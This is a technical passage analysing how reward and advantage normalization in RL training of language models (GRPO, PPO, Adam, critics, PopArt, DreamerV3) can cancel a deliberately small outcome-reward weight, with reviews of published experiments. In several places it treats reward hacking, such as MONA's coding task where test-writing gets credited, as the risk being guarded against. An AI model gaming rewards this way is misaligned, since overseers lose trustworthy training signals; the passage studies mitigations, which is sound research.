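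Pooling also raises the limit on how large a single advantage can be. Suppose approval is constant within each of 128 groups of eight, and only one of the 1,024 rollouts succeeds. That success gets an advantage of 2.6 under group normalization, but about 30 with one divisor for the whole batch. Batch-wide normalization therefore reinforces a first success far more strongly, and again w makes no difference.

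### What the larger scale counts against

Multiplying every advantage by 8 matters only next to something that does not grow with it.

With plain gradient steps, a smaller learning rate can offset such a factor, so *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets it aside in its analysis of GRPO. This works when the standard deviation is constant, but in the table it falls from 0.122 to 0.050 as the last varied prompts become flat, so a fixed learning rate acts like one that rises 2.4-fold. Tuning the learning rate at the start compensates for the initial factor of 8 but not for the later increase, which comes when the outcome already dominates.

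A KL penalty in the loss does not grow with the advantages either. In the earlier case of two equally approved answers, the one with the better outcome started at a probability of 1% and β was 0.04. If the batch also contains the 20 varied prompts, s stays near 0.11, and that answer settles at about 95% for w = 0.1 and 56% for w = 0.01. Without division the figures were 61% and 1.3%, and with group normalization they were 99.8% in both cases. Batch-wide normalization therefore weakens the penalty about ninefold, but w still has some influence as long as approval varies somewhere in the batch. The same applies to an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied.

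The basic version of REINFORCE++ subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before normalizing, which keeps the penalty and the outcome reward in proportion. The version with group means keeps the penalty as a separate term in the loss, where the amplified outcome reward can outweigh it.

PPO's clip also has a fixed size. PPO takes several gradient steps per batch, and when advantages are small, those steps may end well before any action's probability reaches the clip limit. An action with a fifth of another's advantage then changes in probability by roughly a fifth as much. When advantages are large, both actions can reach the limit, so the clip may reduce the difference between the effects of a strong approval signal and a weak outcome signal.

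### Adam rescales gradients too

A designer could try to protect w by leaving advantages unnormalized. But most of these programs train with Adam or its variant AdamW, optimizers that rescale gradients themselves. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. With learning rate η, the parameter moves by

η·m / (√v + ε)

If every gradient becomes ten times smaller, so do m and √v, and the step stays the same except for the effect of the small constant ε.

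Adam can therefore do slowly what batch-wide normalization does at once. The gradient from one minibatch is mostly sampling noise, and the size of that noise is proportional to the spread of the advantages, so √v roughly tracks s. When the last varied prompts in the 100-prompt example become flat, the unnormalized gradients shrink by a factor of 2.4. At a common setting, v keeps 99.9% of its old value at each update, so Adam makes up for most of the shrinkage within one or two thousand updates. This result is derived from Adam's formula. The experiments below test how Adam treats scale, but none uses a reward that combines approval with a small outcome term.

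The closest evidence comes from Xie, Boluki and colleagues (2026), in *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on programming problems twice, once with all advantages multiplied by 1/8 and once without that factor. The typical gradient norm differed 7.6-fold, but the learning curves were indistinguishable. Over the last ten evaluations, the average score was 0.664 with the smaller advantages and 0.655 with the larger ones. Neither run had a KL penalty, so no term of fixed size opposed the reward. Under that condition, a constant factor of 8, nearly the same as in the 100-prompt example, made no visible difference to learning.

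Xie and colleagues point out that ε, AdamW's weight decay and a cap on the gradient norm all prevent the cancellation from being exact. The effect of ε may be larger than it looks. The smaller gradient norm was 0.0022, or about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per parameter if spread evenly over the model, and ε is often set to 10⁻⁸. On this rough estimate, gradients ten times smaller than these would fall below ε, and Adam's steps would begin to shrink with w.

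In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) observed such a threshold in Atari agents. With ε at 0.001, Adam brought the updates for large losses to about the same size, while losses below roughly 1 produced smaller updates. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) isolates the cause in a two-parameter problem. Adam with ε = 10⁻⁸ removed most of the slowdown that smaller gradients should have caused, but the slowdown remained with a large ε or without the division by √v. A designer could therefore preserve the small weight by raising ε or using plain gradient descent. Plain gradient descent can perform poorly, though. Schaul and colleagues found that their Atari agents hardly beat random play without a rescaling optimizer, whatever the learning rate.

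Adam does not reproduce the shift between prompts that group normalization causes. It receives a gradient already averaged over the batch, and *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as rescaling the mixture "without changing its composition". However, Adam rescales each parameter's gradient separately, so if the outcome term influences some parameters that approval hardly affects, those parameters take full-sized steps towards better outcomes at any w. It is unclear how often a language model's parameters divide up this way, since approval and outcome both act through the same text.

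### What a critic removes

The approval an action receives depends partly on the situation. Some programming problems make it easy to write valid tests, and on those nearly every set of tests scores well. One can therefore split approval into two parts,

a = ā(s) + α

where ā(s) is the average approval in state s and α is how far this particular action lies above or below it. In the same way, the outcome is ō(s) + ω. The critic's prediction with the smallest squared error is V(s) = ā(s) + w·ō(s), so the advantage in a single-step episode is

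A = r − V(s) = α + w·ω

The advantages exclude everything the critic can predict from the state. If the overseer scores one problem's tests around 0.5 and another's around 0.9, but hardly distinguishes between actions on the same problem, approval varies a lot in the data but very little in the advantages.

Suppose average approval has a standard deviation of 0.2 between states, and within a state, approval has a standard deviation of 0.01 and w·σo is 0.05. An untrained critic predicts the same value everywhere, so the advantages contain all three sources of variation. Their standard deviation is √(0.04 + 0.0001 + 0.0025), or 0.206. As the critic learns, the first term disappears. The table assumes the program divides the advantages by their standard deviation over the batch.

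| Share of between-state approval variance the critic predicts | s | Amplification factor | Effective weight of the outcome | Advantage gap, success against failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.206 | 4.8 | 6% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.150 | 6.7 | 11% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.081 | 12.3 | 38% | 1.23 |
| 99% | 0.055 | 18.3 | 83% | 1.83 |
| 100% | 0.051 | 19.6 | 96% | 1.96 |

The amplification factor quadruples even though the designer never changes w and the overseer never changes a score. The bottom row matches the row for a GRPO group with an approval spread of 0.01, because a perfect critic and a group mean both subtract the average for the state.

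The differences in approval between states never favoured one action over another. Until the critic learned to predict them, they only added noise to the advantages, which made the divisor large. The outcome has little influence early in training because the critic is still poor. A designer who checks for hacking after a short run may find a small effect that grows as the critic improves.

Schaul and colleagues describe a related problem when an algorithm rescales a critic's errors by their recent size. As the predictions improve, the scaling magnifies the remaining error more, an effect they call noise amplification. In a toy regression whose correct weights are all zero, the rescaling at first sped up learning. Then the error jumped a thousandfold, and the cycle repeated without settling. They studied critic training, but in a single-step episode the advantage equals the critic's error,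 so PPO's normalization applies the same kind of scaling to the policy. Here the remaining error is mostly the outcome reward.

A language model's action contains many tokens, and the critic usually makes a new prediction at each one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, plotted these predictions for mathematical reasoning and found that they differed between right and wrong solutions only near the end. For correct solutions, the prediction then rose to match the reward, and the advantage vanished. With a two-part reward, approval's part of the advantage should vanish first, because the text of a nearly complete action determines most of the overseer's score, while the outcome still depends on later steps. The advantages of the last tokens would therefore come mainly from the outcome reward, although much of that part is due to chance that those tokens do not influence.

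Wang, Li and colleagues give the critic only the prompt, so it makes one prediction per prompt instead of one per token. Every token in the response then gets the same advantage, which is the reward minus the predicted success rate, without division by a standard deviation. With a reward of a + w·o, this method would leave the gap between success and failure at w, apart from Adam's rescaling.

### A critic that learns approval first

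So far we have assumed that the critic has fully learned to predict both parts of the reward. A real critic may learn the outcome part much later than the approval part. Suppose success rates differ between problems with a standard deviation of 0.3. At w = 0.1, this becomes a standard deviation of 0.03 in the reward, which adds 0.0009 to its variance, while approval adds 0.04. Learning to predict approval therefore removes about 98% of the predictable squared error, so a critic with limited capacity or training would reduce its error very little by using any of it on the outcome.

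In the critic example, if the critic can predict approval but not success rates, the advantage variance is 0.0001 + 0.0025 + 0.0009 = 0.0035. The amplification factor is 16.9 instead of 19.6, and the outcome accounts for 97% of the variance. The unlearned success rates add some noise by raising the advantages of all actions on easy problems and lowering them on hard ones. This reduces the amplification slightly, but most of the amplification is present as soon as the critic can predict approval.

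A critic can learn the larger and smaller parts at the same relative rate. In the simplest case, where a linear critic is trained by gradient descent and its two tasks depend on the same input features, both errors shrink by the same percentage at each step. There is some reason to expect larger networks to learn the larger part first. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* trained one model on three data sources of different magnitudes and found that it fitted the large-scale sources first and the small-scale ones last, even with Adam. With a scale-invariant loss, all three sources converged together in about ten steps.

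The effect may be stronger in a critic with separate outputs for approval and outcome on top of shared layers. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that under plain gradient descent, doubling the size of a target quadruples the updates to the layers below. An outcome target scaled to a tenth would then have about a hundredth of the influence on the shared layers. Schaul and colleagues found a similar imbalance in an agent that predicted ten kinds of return with one network. The predictions with large magnitudes dominated training until the researchers rescaled each output separately, after which scores rose substantially.

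### Dividing by the spread of returns

Return scaling divides by the spread of the returns, including the part the critic can predict, whereas advantage normalization divides by the spread of only what the critic failed to predict. In the critic example, the spread of the returns is 0.206 both before and after the critic learns, so the amplification factor stays at 4.8. Once the critic has removed approval, the outcome still makes up most of the advantage, but its absolute size remains limited. For w to cancel under return scaling, approval must stop varying between states as well as within them.

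How quickly the divisor adjusts to such a change depends on how the program averages. Suppose approval becomes flat everywhere after a long period at the old spread. If the running standard deviation weights all data since the start of training equally, the flat period must last about twenty times as long as the earlier one before the factor reaches 15 (ignoring any change in the mean). A running average that gives less weight to older data adjusts much faster.

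Heath trained the agents in MONA's grid world with PPO and a running normalizer for the approval rewards. If such a program later normalizes the advantages too, the second normalization cancels any constant factor from the first, and the amplification again rises as the critic improves.

Schaul and colleagues propose a divisor that depends only on rewards, discounts and returns, averaged over all of the agent's experience. They chose these quantities partly because none of them depends on the learner's competence. For single-step episodes, the divisor reduces to the standard deviation of the reward. The method rescales the critic's errors, but applying the same divisor to the advantages would produce the slow behaviour described above.

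#### PopArt

PopArt, introduced by van Hasselt and colleagues, normalizes the targets that the critic learns to predict. It keeps running estimates of their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and updates them with a small step size β after each new target. Whenever σ changes, PopArt adjusts the weights of the critic's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay unchanged. If the program computes advantages in those units, PopArt changes how well the critic learns but does not amplify the outcome reward.

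*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) uses the method in an agent that also trains its policy on advantages divided by σ. In that agent, w can cancel if eventually only the outcome still makes the returns vary. With the paper's step of 0.0003 per rollout, the factor in the example would climb from 4.8 to 15 after about 10,000 rollouts, or about ten batches in language-model training with 1,024 rollouts per batch. The paper also keeps σ above 0.0001, but this limit is far too low to protect a small weight, since at σo = 0.5 it takes effect only for w below 0.0002.

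van Hasselt and colleagues prove that a normalized target can never exceed √((1 − β)/β) in size. With β = 1/G this is the same as the limit of √(G − 1) for a GRPO group. A step of 0.0003 allows values up to 58, so a rare success among flat returns can produce a much larger spike than in a group of eight.

Fast tracking also has drawbacks. In the Atari game Asterix, the score counter resets at one million, so the agent suddenly loses a million points. Schaul and colleagues saw PopArt's scale jump and the agent's performance collapse repeatedly when this happened.

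#### DreamerV3's floor

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, present DreamerV3, an agent that learns from imagined episodes and uses the same settings for very different tasks. Its advantage is

A = (R − V) / max(1, S)

where R is the return and S is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns, smoothed over time. The divisor can never fall below 1, so the method shrinks large returns but leaves small ones as they are. Hafner and colleagues added this floor because rare rewards can make the standard deviation almost zero, and dividing by it would amplify them "regardless of their size". They also wanted a fixed entropy bonus to keep the agent exploring while rewards are out of reach.

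For the reward a + 0.1·o with both parts between 0 and 1, S can barely exceed 1. The divisor is therefore 1 even when approval is constant, and a success scores 0.1 higher than a failure. Among these return-scaling methods, only DreamerV3's rule reliably preserves the small weight in this example.

This protection depends on the units. If the designer scores both parts from 0 to 100 and approval is constant, successes and failures differ by 10 points at w = 0.1. S is then 10, and the gap after division is 1. At full weight, S would be 100 and the gap would still be 1, so w cancels. The floor preserves the effect of w only while w times the range of the outcome reward is below 1. Above that, the divisor adjusts to a change in scale within a few hundred updates, because S keeps 99% of its old value at each update.

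Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, applied this rule to PPO. They had to slow the smoothing to 99.5% or 99.9%, because with faster tracking the returns on some simulated control tasks gradually fell to zero. They also found that the rule worked best with PPO's usual advantage normalization. This combination is a bad choice for a designer who relies on a small w, because advantage normalization divides without a floor and so still amplifies the small advantages.

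### Pooling the turns of an episode

An agent that acts over several turns gives the algorithm another choice of what to normalize together. In the multi-turn version of GRPO that Wang, Wang and colleagues analyse, a group consists of several conversations from the same starting prompt. The algorithm pools the rewards of every turn in every conversation and computes one mean μ and one standard deviation σ. It standardizes each reward with these values, then sums the standardized rewards from the current turn m to the last turn T:

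Aₘ = r̃ₘ + γ·r̃ₘ₊₁ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵐ·r̃_T, with r̃ = (r − μ)/σ

Their own system gives the final result a weight of 1 and the scores of individual turns a weight of 0.3, but the formula also applies to a down-weighted outcome. Suppose conversations last ten turns, every turn gets the same approval, the outcome reward has weight w and arrives only at the end, and half of the conversations succeed. The pooled standard deviation is then 0.218·w. With γ = 1, successful conversations lead failed ones by w/(0.218·w), or about 4.6, at every turn, so the weight cancels. This gap is larger than the gap of 2 in a single-turn group because nine of the ten turns add no variance to the divisor.

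Summing later rewards also makes the optimization non-myopic, whatever the value of w. Even at w = 0, the reward for passing tests in MONA's coding task would be credited in full to the step that writes the tests, because it is the second step's immediate reward and not part of the added outcome term that w scales.

A designer can keep the method myopic by setting γ = 0, so that each turn gets only its own standardized reward, including any w·o added to it. Pooling the steps still affects the scale. If the overseer gives the first of two steps 0.9 on average and the second 0.6, this difference alone contributes a standard deviation of 0.15. Combined with the within-state figures from the critic example, it gives an amplification factor of 6.3. Subtracting a separate mean for each step would make the advantages less noisy but raise the factor to 19.6.

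## Controlled experiments with small or lightly weighted rewards

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of these derivations. Such a test would train an agent several times on step approval plus a small outcome reward, changing only the normalizer and the weight between runs. Existing experiments combine other rewards, most often correctness with a small reward for format or brevity.

These rewards can stand in for approval and outcome because the algorithm receives only their total. When all answers in a group are equally correct and only a small length reward differs, correctness corresponds to approval, and group normalization treats the length reward exactly as it would treat a down-weighted outcome among equally approved actions. The substitution works less well over a whole training run, because a model can quickly learn to write shorter answers or add the right tags, while a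 better outcome may be hard to find. These experiments can test whether a small weight loses its effect, but none of them measures the resulting damage, including reward hacking of the kind MONA targets.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* gives each answer to a mathematics problem +1 if it agrees with the majority of its group and −1 if it does not. It adds a score for the reasoning, computed from the model's own token probabilities, with a weight of 0.1. This score can shift the reward by at most 0.05. After two passes over 30 competition problems, the small language model Qwen3-1.7B averaged about 2 percentage points higher on four benchmarks than after the same training without the score. A shift of 0.05 should hardly matter when agreeing and disagreeing answers are 2 apart, so the gain suggests that much of the learning came from unanimous groups, where only the score varies and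 dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. The evidence is weak because the comparison included no run without this division, and with so few training problems the gain could be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues offer a cleaner check of whether division changes the balance between a main reward and a bonus. They add a diversity bonus, so training should settle on a mixture of two answers. For groups of four, they calculate that the leading answer ends with a share of 0.875 without division and 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model they trained with division reached 0.695. For groups of eight, the calculated shares are 0.792 and 0.713, and the trained model reached 0.717. Both trained results are within 0.01 of the calculated shares with division. However, the size of the effect varies irregularly with group size, and division makes practically no difference in groups of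 two or at one size between four and eight.

### Removing the division

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed the division in a task with two rewards of unequal size. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer requests by calling external tools. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names and parameters matched a reference. The format reward was 1 if the response had all the required parts in the right order and 0 otherwise. Training used 4,000 examples, four rollouts per question and 100 steps. The table gives averages over five runs on a public tool-use benchmark.

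| | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO with division | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |

An average of 0% means that all five runs failed. Without division, the model learned to call tools about as well as with standard GRPO, and its correctness reward during training rose even higher. But it never learned the format, and it lost what little ability it had to follow it at the start.

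The format reward has a sixth of the range of the correctness reward, so it resembles an outcome reward with a nominal weight of about 0.17. Suppose all four rollouts in a group are equally correct and only one has the right format. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns that rollout's 1-point lead into 2.3. If two rollouts instead score −3 for correctness and two score 3, the standard deviation is 3, and division shrinks a 1-point difference in format to 0.33. Division therefore makes the format signal about seven times as strong in the first group as in the second. If this shift decided the result, the ablation confirms that division can make a small reward effective when a larger one would otherwise dominate it. Liu and colleagues wanted this effect, but a designer who had deliberately given the outcome a small weight would not want it.

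However, removing the division also changed the overall step size. With these two rewards, a group's standard deviation can range from 0 to 3.5. Without division, advantages become larger in groups whose standard deviation exceeds 1 and smaller in the others. Liu and colleagues used the same learning rate and KL coefficient in all runs.

Update steps that were too large might explain the failure, but steps that were too small overall cannot, because the model learned correctness well. Only about 5% of responses are correctly formatted at the start, so fewer than one group in five contains one. If large early updates favour correct tool calls in whatever style the model already uses, the correct format can disappear from the samples. The format reward then has no gradient, because no group contains responses that differ in format.

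Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability. Their own method normalizes each reward separately, then divides all advantages by one batch-wide standard deviation. This last step only sets a common scale for each batch, but some runs failed to converge without it. The scale alone can therefore affect convergence in their experiments.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation often makes little difference elsewhere. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares GRPO with and without this division on simulated control tasks. The mean scores differ by at most 0.003 in every setting except one version of the Pendulum task, where GRPO with division scores lower. The paper attributes this to division giving start states with nearly constant returns the same weight as those where the agent can still improve a lot. This is the shift between groups derived earlier.

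Dividing every group's advantages by the same constant, chosen so that their average size matches GRPO's, would separate the two explanations for the lost format. This would keep the overall scale roughly the same without giving flat groups extra weight. If the format still vanished, the balance between groups would be the likely cause. Liu and colleagues did not include this comparison.

### Changing the weight

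A single pass-or-fail reward is the simplest case in which the weight makes no difference. *Beyond Variance* (2026) describes a method that scores a right answer +1 and a wrong one −λ before group normalization. Normalization turns any two distinct reward values into the same two advantages, so changing λ should have no effect. The paper's training results indeed vary only slightly once λ is 50 or more.

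Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics problems with two rewards, and varied the weight of one. Training ran for 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens earned points equal to the length weight, which they set to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. The table shows how often responses to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, exceeded the limit, with accuracy in brackets.

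| Length weight | GRPO | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% (50.2%) | 0.2% (53.1%) |
| 0.75 | 2.5% (51.2%) | 1.5% (54.4%) |
| 0.5 | 2.3% (52.1%) | 0.8% (53.8%) |
| 0.25 | 4.9% (53.3%) | 3.9% (54.7%) |

Before training, 85.6% of the responses were too long. Under GRPO, lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the result. The test has 30 problems with 16 responses each, so the difference between 2.1% and 2.5% is two responses out of 480. A weight of 0.25 roughly doubled the number of overlong responses, but they remained rare.

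This could be a sign that the weight cancelled. Under GRPO, it does cancel in groups where all answers have the same correctness. Such groups could still affect training, because the program discarded only groups whose total rewards were all equal. For example, a group of 16 wrong answers stayed in training as long as some were too long and others were not.

The results for separate normalization suggest that cancellation is not the whole explanation. That method divides the length reward by its own standard deviation before applying the weight. In a group whose responses are all equally correct, a weight of 0.5 therefore halves the length advantages, and the final batch-wide division cannot restore them relative to the correctness advantages from other groups. Yet violations were just as insensitive to the weight, rising from 0.2% to 0.8% (three more responses) when it was halved.

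The likelier reason is that the length goal is easy. In training curves for a smaller version of the model, both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps. If a weight of 0.5 made this take twice as long, the model would still get there with 300 steps of training left. The length goal also conflicts little with correctness, since shortening a wrong answer loses no correctness reward and many correct answers fit within the limit. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that a weight must be small enough to make up for the difference in difficulty between the two goals.

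The weight should have had some effect in groups where correctness varies. If correctness and length vary equally and independently, the effective weight of length is 50% at full weight, 20% at 0.5 and 6% at 0.25, whether or not the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. AIME accuracy under GRPO rose from 50.2% to 53.3% as the weight fell, although much of that rise could be due to chance. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers, violations under GRPO rose steadily as the weight fell, so division does not cancel the effect of every weight.

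### Weights of one percent

A weight of 0.25 is still fairly large. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing length penalty at weights of 0.2 and 0.01. The penalty applies only to correct answers and grows with their length relative to the rest of the group. At a weight of 0.01, it can reduce a correct answer's reward by at most 1%.

| After 800 training steps | MATH500 tokens | MATH500 score | AIME 2024 tokens |
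|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 5,788 | 87.2 | 12,885 |
| Weight 0.2 | 1,265 | 60.5 | 10,412 |
| Weight 0.01 | 1,349 | 76.0 | 9,544 |

On MATH500, a set of problems mostly of moderate difficulty, penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.2 both shortened the answers by more than three quarters, and the smaller weight had almost as much effect as the larger. This result fits cancellation better than the previous sweep does, because a deduction of 0.01 is negligible next to a reward of 1 unless the algorithm magnifies it, as group normalization does when every answer in a group is correct. The weight still affected accuracy, which fell much further at 0.2.

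Li and colleagues point to another cause. The penalty divides each length by the group's standard deviation of lengths, so when a confident model writes answers of nearly equal length, even one extra token can count as a large deviation. This explains why small differences in length matter within the penalty term, but the term is then multiplied by 0.01. Explaining why the smaller weight works as well as the larger one requires the second division, which is applied to the total reward. A run without that division would show whether it is responsible, but the comparison doesn't include one.

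The table also shows far less shortening on the harder AIME problems. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in *Think Dense, Not Long*, where they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a penalty proportional to the length of correct answers. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, answers shrank from 1,683 to 421 tokens and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. On AIME 2025, answers shrank by only 16% and accuracy rose slightly.

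Peng and colleagues had argued that a fixed penalty is often too lenient on easy problems. Their argument uses advantages before division, and the GSM8K result goes against it. A simple explanation is that many groups on easy problems contain only correct answers, so after division the length penalty alone determines the advantages, at full strength. Easy answers may also contain more text that a model can safely drop, but that would not explain a five-point loss in accuracy.

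In their own method, Peng and colleagues compute separate advantages for correctness and length, without dividing by the standard deviation of the reward, and multiply the length advantage by a weight. Raising this weight from 0.2 to 0.3 and then 0.5 steadily reduced the number of tokens, as expected when normalization does not cancel the weight.

#### From fifteen correct answers to sixteen

Li and colleagues also analyse what happens when nearly all responses in a group are correct, for example 15 out of 16. Their own method multiplies the reward by

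1 / (1 + α·ℓ/ℓ̄)

where ℓ is the length of the response, ℓ̄ is the group's average length and α sets the strength of the penalty. They would like every correct response to keep a positive advantage. This is impossible in such groups, they argue, however small α is. Advantages add up to zero, so if the correct responses dominate the average, those that are longer than usual must fall below it.

The argument holds for a group of 16 correct responses. It needs a correction when only 15 are correct, because the wrong response gets no reward and lowers the group's mean by about a sixteenth. If the wrong response has average length and α is 0.05, a correct response must be about 2.4 times as long as the average before its advantage becomes negative. At α = 0.33, the value that Li and colleagues chose for mathematics, the threshold is 1.3 times the average. A sufficiently small penalty would therefore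 leave all 15 correct responses with positive advantages.

The last wrong answer in a group has a large effect on the other responses' advantages. Suppose that α is 0.05, lengths have a standard deviation of 20%, and one correct response is 20% longer than average. While one of the 16 responses is wrong, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.23 and the long response gets an advantage of +0.22. Once all 16 are correct, the standard deviation drops to 0.009, which raises the amplification factor from about 4 to 110, and the same long response gets an advantage of −1.

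*To Critic Or Not To Critic* notes that a group of up to 16 pass-or-fail rewards has a standard deviation of at least 0.24 if it contains both passes and failures. A small extra term is therefore extremely amplified only when the main reward is the same across the whole group. With approval scores on a fine scale, the amplification would change more gradually.

Li and colleagues discard groups in which every response is correct. With this filter, lowering the penalty strength α from 1 to 0.1 in four steps raised the average length on MATH500 at every step, from 848 to 3,419 tokens. For pass-or-fail rewards, their method penalizes only correct answers, as does the existing penalty that shortened answers equally at 0.01 and 0.2. The two penalties measure length differently, so the comparison does not isolate the filter's effect, but it fits the prediction that a weight matters once such groups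 are removed.

### Did a penalty of 0.01 cause a collapse?

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that a length penalty with a weight of 0.01 on wrong answers can ruin a training run. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, using groups of 16 and 1,200 steps. A correct answer earned 1 point plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. A wrong answer received a separate length term with a weight β of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. All answers could earn another point for format.

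All three runs with a positive β collapsed, with answers becoming very short and accuracy falling sharply. Lee and colleagues conclude that the penalty's presence matters, not its size. If they are right, this would be a clear case of a cancelled weight. The table gives accuracy and average tokens on MATH500 for all five runs, including two with β = 0 that differ only in their random seed.

| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
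|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

The second run without a penalty also collapsed, and up to step 800 it is hard to distinguish from the run with β = 0.01. Each positive weight has only one run. If every run had a 50% chance of collapsing regardless of β, three out of three would collapse one time in eight. The table is therefore weak evidence that the weight of 0.01 caused the collapse.

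Lee and colleagues also count collapses across all the reward designs they tried. All eight designs with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the other six. Such a split would rarely occur by chance. But these designs differ in several ways, and some penalize length much more heavily, so the count is better evidence about strong penalties than about very weak ones.

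#### The claim that advantages diverge

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to groups in which every answer is wrong. In these groups, only the length term differs between answers, so the standard deviation approaches zero as the lengths become more alike. They claim that the advantages therefore grow without limit and produce "explosive gradient spikes".

This contradicts the limit of √(G − 1), which is 3.9 for a group of 16. It also contradicts the paper's own calculation that the advantages in a group of two are exactly 1 and −1. In the proof, the standard deviation goes to zero while the difference between the two lengths stays fixed. That cannot happen with two answers, because the standard deviation is always half the difference.

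Division has a more limited effect in all-wrong groups. It cancels β, so a weight of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a weight of 0.10. This could still matter over a long run, but all-wrong groups are uncommon. Lee and colleagues calculate that they make up 2.8% of the groups for a problem the model solves 20% of the time, and practically none for a problem it solves 70% of the time.

#### The sign of the length term

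The published reward formula raises a further problem. For a wrong answer of ℓ tokens, with a limit of L tokens, the length term is

−β·(1 − ℓ/L)

This deduction is largest for a short answer and disappears at the limit, so the formula favours longer wrong answers. The analysis instead assumes a reward of −β·ℓ, which favours shorter ones. The first formula also appears in an appendix that lists the exact formulas for each run.

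If the training code follows those formulas, the β term worked against shortening and could not have caused the collapse in the way the paper describes. The brevity bonus for correct answers is then the more likely cause. All five runs included it, and when all 16 answers in a group are correct and have the same format, it alone determines the advantages. The model's accuracy on MATH500 before training was 89%, and at that success rate 15% of groups would be entirely correct. Lee and colleagues also attribute the collapse at β = 0 to this bonus.

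The run with β = 0.10 was the last of the four to collapse, as expected if the term lengthened wrong answers, though a single run could collapse last by chance. If the code instead penalized length, both printed versions of the formula have the wrong sign. The brevity bonus is the more useful part of the experiment for a designer with a small outcome weight, because it had a nominal weight of 0.3 and apparently overwhelmed correctness in one of the two runs with no other length term.

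### One vote out of forty

Cancelling a small weight is sometimes harmless. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* studies language models that recommend films, books or music in reply to requests on Reddit. Several people usually answered each request, and one of the rewards it considers is the share of them who named a given title. A title earns 0.025 if one of 40 people named it and 1 if all of them did.

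The training algorithm samples eight lists per request and normalizes the rewards separately at each position in the list. If only one of the eight lists has a rewarded title at some position, that title gets the same advantage whether one person named it or all 40 did, so group normalization can amplify a single vote up to 40-fold relative to a unanimous one. By contrast, the paper shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation stays within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant.

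In one run, training on this averaged reward went badly wrong. Llama-3.2-3B's KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47 within about 850 steps. When normalization used one standard deviation per position, computed across the whole batch, training on the averaged reward kept improving.

But the same reward with group normalization worked well on another model, Qwen3.5-2B. The model's recall, the share of people's suggestions that appear in its list, was 22.5%, compared with 22.0% with batch-wide normalization. Over three random seeds, the averaged reward also did as well as a simpler one that gives 1 for any title that anyone named. The paper therefore calls the 40-fold amplification "a worst case, not a typical outcome".

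The successful run used a different model from the failed run and added small extra rewards and a token limit to keep the lists near 20 titles. Either the model or these additions could have prevented the divergence.

Group normalization did change how the model responded to the reward. In a separate experiment, the researchers averaged the reward over one, two, four or all of the people who had answered. Averaging over more people made the reward finer and less noisy, and with batch-wide normalization, recall on validation data rose by about 1.4 points. With group normalization, this gain disappeared.

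The data help to explain why the worst case was rare. Half of the film requests had at most two people answering, so for most of them division could at most double the relative weight of a vote. About nine in ten of the suggested titles had only one vote, but these are also real recommendations, so amplifying their votes still trains the model towards titles that count in the recall score. By contrast, a designer who sets w = 0.1 because the outcome reward may favour unwanted behaviour faces a tenfold amplification of that reward in flat groups.

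## Experiments with other ways of normalizing

A designer who wants a small outcome weight to stay small can replace the normalizer that cancels it. Researchers have published several replacements, but most are meant to strengthen a reward that has too little effect under GRPO. Good results in those experiments do not show that a replacement preserves the outcome weight w, so its formula has to be checked separately.

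In the earlier example, with w = 0.1 and σo = 0.5, GRPO puts a success ahead of an equally approved failure by 0.39 when approval has a standard deviation of 0.25. The gap grows to 1.96 at a standard deviation of 0.01 and to 2 when approval is exactly flat. A normalizer preserves the weight if this gap stays proportional to w and does not grow as approval flattens. The absolute size of the gap matters less, because a different learning rate can offset it.

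### Subtracting the mean only

Dr. GRPO leaves out the division:

A = r − mean(r) = Δa + w·Δo

The gap is then w, regardless of the spread of approval. Dr. GRPO was meant to address a different bias. As *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* explains, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra influence to prompts on which nearly all rewards are 1 or nearly all are 0.

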